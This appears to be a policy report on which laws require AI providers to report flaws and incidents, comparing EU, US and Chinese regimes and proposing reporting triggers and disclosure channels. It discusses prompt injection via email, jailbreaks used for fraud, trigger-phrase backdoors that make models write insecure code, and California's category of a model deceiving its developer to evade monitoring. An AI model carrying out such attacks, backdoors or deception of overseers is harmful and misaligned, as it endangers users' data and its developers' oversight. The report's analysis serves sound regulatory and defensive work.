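The manufacturer of a covered product must notify the authorities of actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. Active exploitation requires a malicious actor, so a researcher who demonstrates a flaw in good faith doesn't trigger the duty. SCHUTZWERK reports that the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, has clarified that published attack code doesn't trigger it either if nobody has observed an attack. The manufacturer must report a vulnerability in a third-party component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product.

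Addleshaw Goddard explains that a manufacturer need not report exploitation it knew about before the duty takes effect on 11 September 2026. If it knew only of the vulnerability and learns of an attack after that date, it must report.

The Act excludes medical devices, including AI systems sold as medical devices, as well as motor vehicles and certified aviation products, all of which have their own EU rules. Services that fall outside the Act because they run purely online may come under NIS 2, an EU directive on the security of important organisations. NIS 2 requires medium-sized and larger cloud companies, including those that deliver software as a service, to report significant incidents. It doesn't require them to report a vulnerability that hasn't caused or contributed to an incident.

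### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate reporting duties for the developers of powerful general-purpose models and the providers of high-risk systems. Both concern "serious incidents". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amended law, gives the definition. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

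- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

If a chatbot's medical advice leads to someone's death, that is a serious incident even if nobody tampered with the chatbot. The definition is less clear about security failures. The leak of the law firm's messages caused no deaths, and would qualify mainly if it breached obligations protecting a fundamental right. It arguably did, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. But on that reading many small leaks would also be "serious", which legislators probably did not intend.

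#### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough that their failures could affect society widely. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can designate others. Providers must track serious incidents and report relevant information about them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also inform national authorities where appropriate.

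This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that they did not suspend the obligations for general-purpose models.

How the provider distributes the model makes little difference. Freshfields lists the Commission's examples of ways a general-purpose model reaches the EU market, including a programming interface, a public repository, a web chatbot and a mobile app. The provider of a browser-only chatbot that falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act can therefore still have a duty under Article 55 if the model is large enough. Releasing the weights openly does not remove that duty.

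Article 55 gives little detail on how to carry out the duty. Much of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Signatories agree to look for incidents in outside sources, such as news reports and research, and to make it easier for deployers and users to report incidents to them. This matters because a developer often can't directly observe the systems that other companies build with its model.

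The code also goes beyond the Act's definition by having signatories report serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, including the theft of its weights. A stolen model may not have hurt anyone yet, so the code is closer to security law on this point.

#### High-risk systems

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products, in the country where the incident occurred. Under the 2026 amendments, a company that developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model generally reports to the AI Office instead, which passes the information to a national authority.

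On paper, Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* page on its draft reporting guidance gives August 2026, and although that page predates the amendments, they did not postpone Article 73. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes 2 August 2026 as the date when the provisions that had not been postponed began to apply. However, the amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery and toys.

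The most natural reading is that Article 73 is in force but doesn't yet bind anyone, because no system is legally high-risk. A provider of recruitment software probably won't receive reports under it, or have to send them, before December 2027.

Under Article 73, providers that already have equivalent reporting duties in other EU laws will have to report only breaches of fundamental rights obligations. The same goes for providers of AI in medical devices. This avoids duplicate reports, but it means that no single authority will receive reports of every serious AI incident.

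### American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. The laws define these as models trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Law firms differ on when Illinois's requirements take effect. Wilson Sonsini (2026) says that most provisions of SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) appears to date incident reporting from 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that many obligations begin in 2028. On any reading, California's is the only one of the three reporting duties in force in late 2026.

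All three laws use the term "critical safety incident". In California's law it covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit does not count.

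Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that all three states exclude harm from information that was already public.

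Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as substantially modelled on California's. Summaries can make the definition sound broader than it is. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, for instance, lists unauthorised access to model weights as a reportable event without mentioning injury. Under California's wording, a developer would not have to report stolen weights under that heading until someone was hurt, whereas the EU's code of practice treats the theft itself as reportable.

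Deception of the developer is the only one of the four events that developers must report even if it causes no harm. This is the closest American law comes to requiring reports of dangerous model behaviour. But the requirement excludes behaviour during evaluations, which is much of what developers are likely to discover on purpose, and the behaviour must still indicate a greater risk of catastrophe.

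California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's will go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Illinois's will go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Illinois will also set up a way for the public to report, as California's law does.

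Many duties in these laws apply only to "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but California requires every frontier developer to report incidents. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes the Illinois bill as doing the same.

However, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. These counts rely partly on outside estimates because developers often don't publish how much computing they used. Because the threshold measures computing rather than capability, a developer with efficient methods could train one of the most capable models and remain below it. Developers above the threshold are covered wherever they are located, as long as users in these states can access their models, according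 to Crowell & Moring.

#### Federal law, data breaches and securities

The United States has no general federal law that requires AI providers to report flaws or incidents. An executive order created a regime for frontier models, but Crowell & Moring describe it as voluntary. Federal reporting duties do exist for particular products. For example, companies that operate automated driving systems must report certain crashes to the national road safety agency.

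General laws that were not written for AI can still apply to an AI failure. Every American state has a data breach law, which typically requires a company to tell people when an outsider obtains certain kinds of personal data about them, such as Social Security or bank account numbers. Many of these laws also require the company to notify the state's attorney general, often only when the breach affects more than a certain number of people. The law firm might have to notify a client whose bank details were in the leaked messages, but the breach law might not apply if the messages contained only legal strategy, which could be far more damaging.

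The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, uses a wider definition of personal data. The organisation that decides how the data is used must report a breach to the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In the email case, that organisation is probably the law firm. The AI provider processes the messages on the firm's behalf, so it would have to tell the firm about the breach.

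Securities law requires companies with shares listed in the United States to disclose any cybersecurity incident that is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. The report is public, unlike most of the others described here. But a leak that ruins one customer can be immaterial to a company worth billions, and a vulnerability that no one has exploited is not an incident under this rule.

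### China

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. It must also act and report when it finds someone using the service for illegal activities.

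This duty depends on the content, whether or not an attacker was involved or anyone was harmed. If a tester used a jailbreak to make a public chatbot produce banned political material, the provider would probably have to report the material even if nobody else had seen it. A flaw that let a stranger read private email would not trigger this duty by itself. "Illegal content" also covers much that other countries protect as free speech, so these reports would be a poor guide to safety in the sense used elsewhere.

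A separate Chinese regulation comes closer to mandatory vulnerability reporting in the usual sense. Since September 2021, it has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within days, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The regulation covers software and hardware but was not written with AI models in mind. An installed AI app seems likely to qualify as a network product, but it is less certain whether a model that runs only on the provider's servers would.

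### A standard is not a law

ETSI, a European standards body, has published EN 304 223, a standard on securing AI systems from design to retirement. It is based on a voluntary code of practice by the UK government. ETSI asks developers and the organisations that operate AI systems to publish a clear vulnerability disclosure policy and to prepare and test a plan for handling incidents. Developers should supply security updates where possible and tell operators about them, and have a plan for when they can't supply one. Both groups should also help affected users during and after an incident.

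These are duties to receive reports, handle flaws and warn customers. The standard doesn't require companies to notify an authority, and ignoring it doesn't in itself break the law. It can still have legal consequences if a customer writes it into a contract or a government requires it from suppliers. EU product law also presumes that a company following certain standards meets the legal requirements they cover, once the Commission has cited those standards in the Official Journal. The title "European standard" is not enough to create this presumption.

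### The duties side by side

| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Who receives the report | Does a flaw that has harmed nobody count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (reporting since 11 September 2026) | Makers of installed software and connected devices | Active exploitation of a vulnerability, or a severe security incident | National CSIRT and ENISA | Only after an attack, or an incident capable of causing harm |
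| AI Act, Article 55 (since 2 August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No, though the code of practice adds serious security breaches |
| AI Act, Article 73 (little or no effect before 2 December 2027) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | National market surveillance authority or AI Office | No |
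| California SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Only if the model deceives its developer in the way defined |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Broadly as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027 or 2028) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Broadly as in California |
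| China's generative AI measures (since August 2023) | Providers of services to the public | Illegal content or illegal use | Relevant authorities | Yes, if it has produced illegal content |
| China's vulnerability rules (since September 2021) | Makers of network products, possibly including AI | Any vulnerability in the product | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Yes |
| GDPR | Organisations that decide how personal data is used | Personal data breach | Data protection authority | No, a breach must have occurred |
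| US state breach laws | Organisations holding certain personal data | Outsider obtains the data | Affected people, often also the attorney general | No |
| US securities rules | Listed companies | Material cybersecurity incident | Investors, through a public filing | No |

### One company, three products

Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations. It offers the model through a chatbot app for phones and sells other businesses access through an API. It also releases the weights of a smaller model, trained with 10²⁴ calculations, for anyone to download. An attacker then finds and exploits a way to make both models reveal files that users have shared with them, but nobody is injured.

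The chatbot app is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the large model behind it is part of that product. The company must notify its CSIRT and ENISA once it has reliable evidence of the attack. If the company also offers the chatbot as a website, the Act would not cover the website alone. But the two versions share a model, so an attack through the website may reveal an exploited vulnerability in the app's remote processing, and a cautious company would report it.

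Customers reach an AI company's programming interface remotely and install nothing, so the Commission considers it a service, not a product. If an attacker steals files through a travel app that a customer with five employees has built on the interface, the customer must notify the authorities, even though it can neither inspect the model nor fix it. The AI company has no matching duty for the interface, but it may have to report an incident under NIS 2 or tell the customer about a breach of personal data.

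Companies that sell such interfaces often give developers a small program to install that handles the connection. This program runs on the customer's side, can't work without the company's servers, and exists to help sell a service. It arguably meets the tests for a commercial product with remote data processing, which would bring the interface within the Act after all. It is unclear how far this argument goes, and providers have good reason to want the Commission to clarify this.

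The smaller model, which has open weights, is below the EU's and California's computing thresholds, so Article 55 presumably doesn't apply and SB 53 doesn't either. Whether the company is a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act depends on the licence and the business model. It probably isn't one if the licence is fully open, the source code is public and the company makes no money from the release. But if it released the weights to attract customers to its paid services, it may be one. Anyone who builds the weights into a commercial app becomes the manufacturer of that app. CMS adds that fine-tuning (training a model further on new data) strongly indicates a substantial modification, which can make the person who does it a manufacturer too.

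Article 55 and SB 53, the laws on large models, apply to the model itself, whether the harm comes through the app, the website or the interface. They probably require little in this case. California's SB 53 doesn't apply to stolen files when nobody is injured and there is no catastrophic risk, but Article 55 might apply if the theft breaches fundamental rights obligations.

If a user had instead died after following the chatbot's advice, Article 55 would probably require a report. The Cyber Resilience Act would not, because no attacker exploited a vulnerability and the product's security was not affected. SB 53 would probably not apply either, since bad advice is neither a loss of control nor a catastrophe as the law defines it.

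### Incidents, and vulnerabilities once attackers use them

In most cases in the EU and the United States, AI laws require reports of incidents, while EU product law requires reports of vulnerabilities only once attackers exploit them. This common summary needs some corrections.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an incident can be severe even if it did no damage. If an intruder reaches the system a provider uses to send out model updates, the provider may have to report it even if the intruder changed nothing. The provider is reporting an event, and may not yet know which vulnerability made it possible.

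AI laws also differ in what they require providers to report. California's rule on models that deceive their developers covers a behaviour, and the code of practice under Article 55 includes security breaches that have not yet hurt anyone. Some laws also require regular reports, whether or not anything has happened. California and Illinois require large developers to publish a transparency report, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, before releasing a new frontier model. An authority could learn from this summary about a general weakness, such as a model's tendency to help with dangerous biology. But the developer chooses the level of detail and writes the summary before release, so it would not include a flaw that a researcher finds a week later.

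China is the exception because its vulnerability rules require a report when the maker discovers a weakness, even if no one has exploited it. Its generative AI measures can also require a report after a single illegal answer. An AI provider that sells the same installed app in Shanghai and Berlin may therefore have to tell the Chinese government about a vulnerability that it doesn't have to report to any European authority until someone exploits it.

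## Deciding which AI flaws have to be reported

The Chinese and European rules both use the software security concept of a vulnerability, which fits some AI flaws much better than others. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a flaw that lets an attacker steal data through an AI assistant must be reported once someone has used it. The Act doesn't require reports about a chatbot's tendency to give dangerous advice, no matter how many people the advice hurts. Jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give answers its developer trained or instructed it not to give, are the hardest to classify, and most of them probably don't have to be reported.

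### Why software definitions fit AI badly

A typical software vulnerability is a mistake in the code that an attacker can exploit and a programmer can fix. The CVE catalogue's definition, quoted in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), also requires a negative effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. This roughly means that someone can read data they shouldn't see, alter something they shouldn't control, or stop the system from working.

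A flaw in an AI model is often a tendency rather than a faulty line of code. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Users expect it to miss some spam, so a report of one missed message is of little use, and even thousands of misses may not change much. A report of an easy way to get any message past the filter is valuable. Some other failures are unacceptable even once. Somebody has to decide how to classify each behaviour, and both the outsiders who report flaws and the company can get it wrong. With a social network's moderation system, for example, an outsider can collect mistakes that look damning but are within the normal error rate, while the company can reject a valid report on statistical grounds that nobody outside can check.

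Many AI failures break a content policy without crossing a security boundary. If a chatbot writes something abusive, its users' data is still private and its servers still work. If any behavior the developer didn't intend counted as a loss of integrity, every wrong answer would be a security problem.

Finally, a flaw may have no complete fix, as in the example of the retrained email assistant. Cattell and colleagues note that a provider may even have to redefine the model's purpose. Users of a hosted model often can't see which version they are using, and once the provider has changed the model, an outsider can no longer reproduce the original flaw.

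### The EU definition, element by element

Five cases show where the EU definition works and where it doesn't:

- **Server bug:** a chatbot shows some users other people's conversations.
- **Prompt injection:** a stranger's email makes an assistant send out private messages, as in the law firm's case.
- **Jailbreak:** one technique gets a model to answer many kinds of request that it should refuse.
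- **Hidden trigger:** someone has trained a model so that a particular phrase makes it write insecure code, and anyone can download its weights.
- **Harmful advice:** a chatbot tends to tell people with symptoms of a heart attack to wait until morning.

When the Cyber Resilience Act covers a product, the provider has a duty to report a weakness only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission.

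AI flaws easily meet the Act's requirement of a weakness. The Act covers any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. It doesn't mention code, and "susceptibility" describes a model's tendencies quite well. Its definition of a cyber threat comes from an earlier EU law and includes potential events that could harm a system's users or other people. The Act's definition of a vulnerability is broader than the one Cattell and colleagues quote from the CVE catalogue.

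The meaning of "reliable evidence" is less clear. In *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, Ruohonen and Timmers (2024) ask whose evidence counts and warn that companies may report too little if they alone decide. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) list possible sources, including customers, security firms, government agencies and the manufacturer's own monitoring. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a manufacturer is aware of exploitation once an initial assessment gives it a "reasonable degree of certainty". The final version keeps this test, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

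The requirement of a malicious actor excludes good-faith findings. According to the FAQs, vulnerabilities found through a bug bounty or by a hired testing laboratory don't have to be reported unless there is evidence of earlier malicious use. But the manufacturer must report an exploited vulnerability even if no fix exists, so a provider can't avoid the duty on the grounds that nobody knows how to eliminate prompt injection.

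The Act doesn't define "malicious actor" or "system owner". One of its recitals, which help courts interpret the law but aren't binding, describes active exploitation as a security breach that affects users or other people and results from a malicious actor using a flaw in the product. Neither the FAQs' answers on exploitation nor the reporting section of the draft guidance gives an AI example. All the results in this table are therefore interpretations, even those that seem obvious.

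| Case | Weakness | Reliable evidence | Malicious actor | No permission from the system's owner | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server bug | Yes | Logs or complaints | Only if someone uses the bug on purpose | Yes, if so | Reportable after deliberate misuse |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Often the injected text itself | Yes | Yes | Reportable |
| Jailbreak | Arguably | Conversation logs | Depends on the user's purpose | Disputable | Usually not reportable |
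| Hidden trigger | Yes, if the weights are part of a covered product | Hard to get, because copies run elsewhere | Yes, once someone uses the trigger | Usually yes | Reportable after use |
| Harmful advice | A flaw, but with nothing to exploit | Conversation logs or complaints | No | Not relevant | Not reportable |

The server bug is an ordinary software mistake that could expose thousands of private conversations, but nobody has exploited it if users saw the conversations by accident. The provider might still have to report it as a severe incident, because the Cyber Resilience Act's articles cover harm to a product's ability to protect sensitive data. But the same recital describes severe incidents as ones affecting the manufacturer's development, production or maintenance processes, and SAFECode, a software industry group, uses that narrower test in advising companies. On the narrower reading,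 the provider would report the leak under data protection law and might not have to report it under the Act.

Prompt injection meets every element. This holds even though the assistant used only access that the law firm had given it, because the stranger had no permission to direct the assistant. It is harder to decide which company's product contains the weakness. CMS writes that with commercial models the vulnerability typically arises in the integration, meaning the way a company connects the model to documents, emails and tools. The duty to notify would then fall on the company that built the assistant.

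A malicious actor planted the hidden trigger, but planting a weakness is different from exploiting it. The definition requires exploitation in a system, which most naturally means that someone has used the trigger on a running copy. The people running those copies may never notice, since the output looks like any other code. If the publisher planted the trigger, the company with the duty to report is also the attacker. If an outsider planted it by breaking into the provider's training or release process, the provider may have to report a severe incident before anyone uses the trigger.

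Ordinary malicious code in a model file is easier to classify than a trigger trained into the weights, because it runs on the victim's computer without permission as soon as the file loads. It is also easier to look for, because the trigger is spread across numbers that nobody can read as instructions. CMS reports that a company scanning one large model repository found around 350,000 unsafe or suspicious issues.

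Harmful advice fails because there is no attacker, only a user who asks an honest question and a chatbot that answers it badly.

### Jailbreaking a model through one's own account

Suppose a customer logs in to a chatbot app with their own account and uses a jailbreak to get help with a fraud. They haven't stolen a password or seen anyone else's data.

This could reasonably be considered active exploitation. The model is susceptible to a technique that defeats its safeguards, and the fraud could harm other people. The provider has the whole conversation in its logs, so it may have better evidence of the user's purpose than most software makers get. The model runs on the provider's system, and the provider's terms of use presumably forbid jailbreaks, so the user acted without the owner's permission.

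The argument from the terms of use is weak, however. The provider did permit the customer to send messages to the model, and the customer broke a rule about what to send. If breaking such a rule were enough, each company's contract would determine its duties under public law, and a provider that allowed its customers to do anything would have nothing to report. It is also unclear which system matters. If it is the phone on which the customer installed the app, the customer owns it and has given permission.

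The recital's reference to a security breach is a better reason to exclude the case. The customer received text that the provider didn't want to supply, but gained no access to anyone's data or to functions reserved for others. Even if the customer used the answer to break into a hospital, the hospital's own weakness would have let the attacker in. A lawyer could argue that the jailbreak still resulted in a security breach affecting another person, but it would be strange to treat the chatbot as the vulnerable product.

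The most plausible reading is that an ordinary jailbreak through one's own account isn't reportable. It becomes reportable if a malicious user uses it to gain something they had no right to access, such as another customer's files or the ability to run commands on the provider's servers.

The user's purpose also matters. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot out of curiosity isn't obviously malicious but isn't testing it to improve security either, and the Act doesn't say how to treat them. If the model's weights are public and the user runs a copy on their own computer, the definition doesn't apply, because the user owns the system they are jailbreaking.

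Even if regulators decided that jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities, they would still have to decide how to count them, because a notification covers a vulnerability rather than each use of it. If the model's general susceptibility to jailbreaks is one vulnerability, the provider might notify only once. If each technique is a separate vulnerability, the provider of a popular chatbot could be sending notifications constantly, many of them about slight variations in wording.

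### Does a CVE number suit an AI flaw?

Cattell and colleagues could point to only two CVE records for machine learning systems in 2024. One concerned an email security product whose model an attacker could copy, and the other a way to run code through a language model. CERT/CC published a notice about a method for evading another company's malware detector, but the method received no CVE number. The CVE catalogue has since become more useful for AI. In 2025 Microsoft assigned a CVE number to a flaw in its Copilot assistant, much like the law firm's, that let an outsider extract data with an email.

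A CVE number works best when others can identify the affected version and check whether they have it. The hidden trigger fits this fairly well, because a downloaded file stays the same and its users need to know which file to delete. The server bug is clearly a security flaw, but a number is less useful to customers who can't see the version and have nothing to install. Hosted services like this do sometimes get CVE numbers, though Cattell and colleagues describe them as rare. A jailbreak could get a number if it crossed a security boundary, but harmful advice does not fit the definition.

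Cattell and colleagues suggest a parallel catalogue called "Common Flaws and Exposures", and *Building Trust* (2024) proposes that a neutral central body assign the numbers after the reporter and the provider have analysed a safety problem. A flaw such as harmful advice would then have a public record that others could cite. The catalogue would not settle how often a behaviour must occur before it gets a number. A lack of agreed categories is less of an obstacle, since the CVE system began in 1999, years before it had a standard list of weakness types.

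### The case for covering all flaws

Longpre and colleagues designed their FLARE-AI form to accept every kind of AI flaw and incident, and to sort the reports afterwards. They argue mainly that the person who finds a problem often can't tell which category it belongs to, and that existing forms differ in what they accept. Of the 12 reporting systems they compared, the four run by AI developers accept either vulnerabilities or safety incidents. Three public incident databases accept vulnerabilities, hazards and all incidents without restriction, but can't fix the problems reported to them.

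The distinction between vulnerabilities and other flaws can also be arbitrary. Longpre and colleagues define both vulnerabilities and hazards as conditions that may lead to an incident. Security professionals use the first term, while safety engineers use the second. A duty to report only vulnerabilities could therefore exclude a danger just because safety engineers are the ones who usually study it.

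Cattell and colleagues would define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. Developers would state both in an extended model card, published with the model, and an independent panel would settle disputes. This gives people a standard for judging the model's behaviour, but it also lets a provider limit what counts as a flaw by promising very little. The proposal partly addresses this by letting the scope expand to include common uses that the developer did not foresee. The word "unexpected" is also a problem, since developers now expect jailbreaks but may still need to hear about new ones.

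Public AI failures support a broad definition of a reportable flaw. Piao and colleagues matched 320 AI incidents to companies whose disclosure policies mention AI, and found that most public incidents concern content safety, whereas companies and academics concentrate on technical vulnerabilities. The incidents come from a database that relies on journalists, users and researchers. An offensive chatbot is more likely to appear there than a quiet theft of data, so content safety probably accounts for a smaller share of all incidents than the database suggests.

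### The case for a narrow duty

A company that may have only 24 hours to notify an authority needs a test it can apply quickly. SAFECode tells companies that whether they must report usually depends on whether there is reliable evidence of malicious exploitation or of compromised development processes. No comparably simple test exists for whether a chatbot's medical advice is bad enough to report.

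Piao and colleagues describe the view that AI vulnerabilities aren't special. The test is whether someone has violated a security property, such as the confidentiality of data, regardless of whether they used a malicious database command or a malicious prompt. This view covers prompt injection without a new definition and lets authorities handle it with existing staff and procedures. A broad duty would also bring in far more reports, and most submissions to the US government's platform were invalid even though it dealt with conventional security flaws.

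A broad reading of "vulnerability" would also affect other parts of the Act that use the word. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities where their risk assessment makes this requirement applicable. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a vulnerability is known if it is in a prominent public database, a researcher has told the manufacturer about it, or reliable media have reported it prominently. Jailbreaks of well-known chatbots would often meet this test, so if jailbreaks are vulnerabilities, almost every provider would be releasing products with known vulnerabilities and relying on its risk assessment to justify this. Providers already face that problem with prompt injection, and a broader definition would extend it to most of what a model can do wrong.

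These arguments mostly concern different duties. FLARE-AI is a form for receiving reports, and Cattell and colleagues propose a process for handling them. Neither requires a company to alert a government within 24 hours. A law could require providers to accept and assess reports of any flaw, but require urgent notification only for exploited security flaws. That seems better than using one definition for both duties. The Cyber Resilience Act uses "vulnerability" throughout, so it doesn't require a provider to have a channel for reports of harmful advice.

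### Where providers draw the line

Providers already make these distinctions when they decide which reports to reward. Google's reward programme for AI flaws defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three, according to Longpre and colleagues. Google sends reports of content violations to separate channels. OpenAI has separate forms for vulnerabilities and harmful content, though the two can overlap.

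Google's split is reasonable for a bounty, which pays for individual findings. A researcher who shows that a prompt can extract someone's data has found a specific problem that an engineer can reproduce. Anyone with enough patience can get a long series of offensive answers, and Google would spend a lot paying for each one and learn little. But a researcher who finds a serious content problem gets no reward and may not know where to report it.

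Other companies draw similar lines, to judge from the 48 companies out of 264 whose policies Piao and colleagues found to mention AI vulnerabilities explicitly:

| Type of problem | How often policies put it in scope |
|---|---|
| Violations of security goals | 91% |
| Extraction of the model | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 17% |

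These policies do not affect the legal duty. A provider that closes a report as outside its bounty may still have to notify the authorities if the report contains reliable evidence of an attack. It may not have to notify them of a flaw that earns a large reward, because the person who found it meant no harm.

### Three possible triggers

In the email case, the provider's duty to report began on a different date depending on whether the law's trigger was the flaw's existence, its exploitation or the harm it caused. The table shows how each trigger applies to the five cases, with "flaw" defined broadly for the existence trigger.

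| Case | Existence | Exploitation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server bug | When the provider learns of it | Only if someone misuses it on purpose | When someone sees another user's private conversation |
| Prompt injection | When a researcher reports it | At the first successful manipulation, even if no data gets out | When private messages get out |
| Jailbreak | Almost permanently, since most models probably have some | Usually never, if the customer uses their own account | When someone acts on the answer and the provider finds out |
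| Hidden trigger | When anyone finds it and tells the provider | When someone uses it and somebody notices | When the insecure code leads to damage |
| Harmful advice | When tests show that it is too frequent | Never | When a user is hurt and somebody makes the connection |

A harm trigger covers some flaws that an exploitation trigger does not. Harmful advice, or a server bug that nobody misuses, can do great damage without any exploitation. With prompt injection, exploitation comes before harm, so an exploitation trigger covers the same cases earlier. The harm trigger in the EU's AI Act therefore adds to the exploitation trigger in the Cyber Resilience Act, although it applies to fewer providers and requires more serious harm than the table assumes.

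The hidden trigger is the best argument for requiring providers to report a flaw even without evidence that anyone has exploited it. A trigger is unlikely to have an innocent explanation, and such discoveries should be rare enough for an authority to handle. The provider also can't monitor copies of the model on other people's computers, so waiting for evidence of exploitation means relying on victims to recognise an attack designed to look like normal output.

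Jailbreaks and harmful advice are the best arguments against requiring providers to report every flaw individually. Reporting each new example would produce many notifications that models sometimes misbehave, which the authority already knows. It would learn more from regular figures, such as the share of a fixed set of test requests on which a model gives dangerous advice, and whether that share is rising. This fits the view of Cattell and colleagues that a model's ordinary mistakes need to be judged collectively. Somebody other than the provider would have to choose the test requests, because a provider could pick ones its model already handles well.

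## Opening a channel for reports from outside

A fixed set of test requests can only measure failures that somebody thought to look for. Providers learn about many others from outsiders, who need a place to send reports and some confidence that they won't get into trouble for it. Most of the choices in setting up such a channel are familiar from ordinary software, but AI providers have made them very differently, and many providers haven't made them at all.

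### A contact point that people can find

Piao and colleagues give the fullest picture. They drew their 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. For each company, they looked for a security.txt file (a standard file that gives a website's security contact), checked the main bounty platforms, and searched the web and the company's own site. They found no channel at 96 companies, or 36%. They may have missed a few channels, but a researcher trying to report a flaw would probably have missed those too. Of all 264 companies, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying and 8% gave little more than an email address.

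Companies whose systems outsiders can reach most easily were the most likely to have a reporting channel. Only 8% of companies that provide models had no channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms, which Piao and colleagues think may be harder for attackers to reach.

A provider can have one address for all reports or separate ones for security and safety. With one address, the reporter doesn't have to classify the problem, while separate ones send the report straight to the right team. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three addresses and that even experienced AI researchers didn't know which to use. OpenAI (2026) has two bounty programmes but moves reports between them, so a wrong guess does the reporter little harm. Anthropic has closed its unpaid disclosure programme and sends everyone to its paid one.

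When a company builds an assistant on someone else's model, the researcher in the email case may not know who trained that model. Piao and colleagues recommend that app makers either forward reports about the model to its provider or name the provider and link to its disclosure policy.

When a channel is hard to find, flaws tend to appear on social media first. According to Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, people either email the developer and hear nothing more about the flaw or publicly shame the company. A provider that keeps learning about its flaws from public posts should ask the people who wrote the posts whether they had tried to report the flaws to it.

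### What testers may do

A disclosure policy tells testers which products they may test and which flaws the company wants to hear about. Only 18% of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws explicitly. The earliest mention that Piao and colleagues found, in Tripadvisor's policy of December 2018, was there to exclude the company's AI systems. They sorted the companies into three groups:

| Group | Companies | Approach to AI flaws |
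|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | Nine invite reports and explain their rules, 29 merely list AI products or types of flaw, and eight offer a separate, unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 | They accept reports but don't mention AI flaws |
| Restrictive | 103 | 96 have no channel at all, and seven refuse reports about AI |

The label "restrictive" can mislead, because most companies given it have no channel for reports of any kind, not just reports about AI. Companies whose policies don't mention AI may still act on reports about it. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had such a policy and fixed a serious prompt injection flaw. The study covers only published policies, so it can't show how companies treat the reports they get. It also stops at August 2025, and some of it is already out of date. It puts OpenAI among the companies with an unpaid side channel, but OpenAI opened a paid programme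 for safety problems in March 2026.

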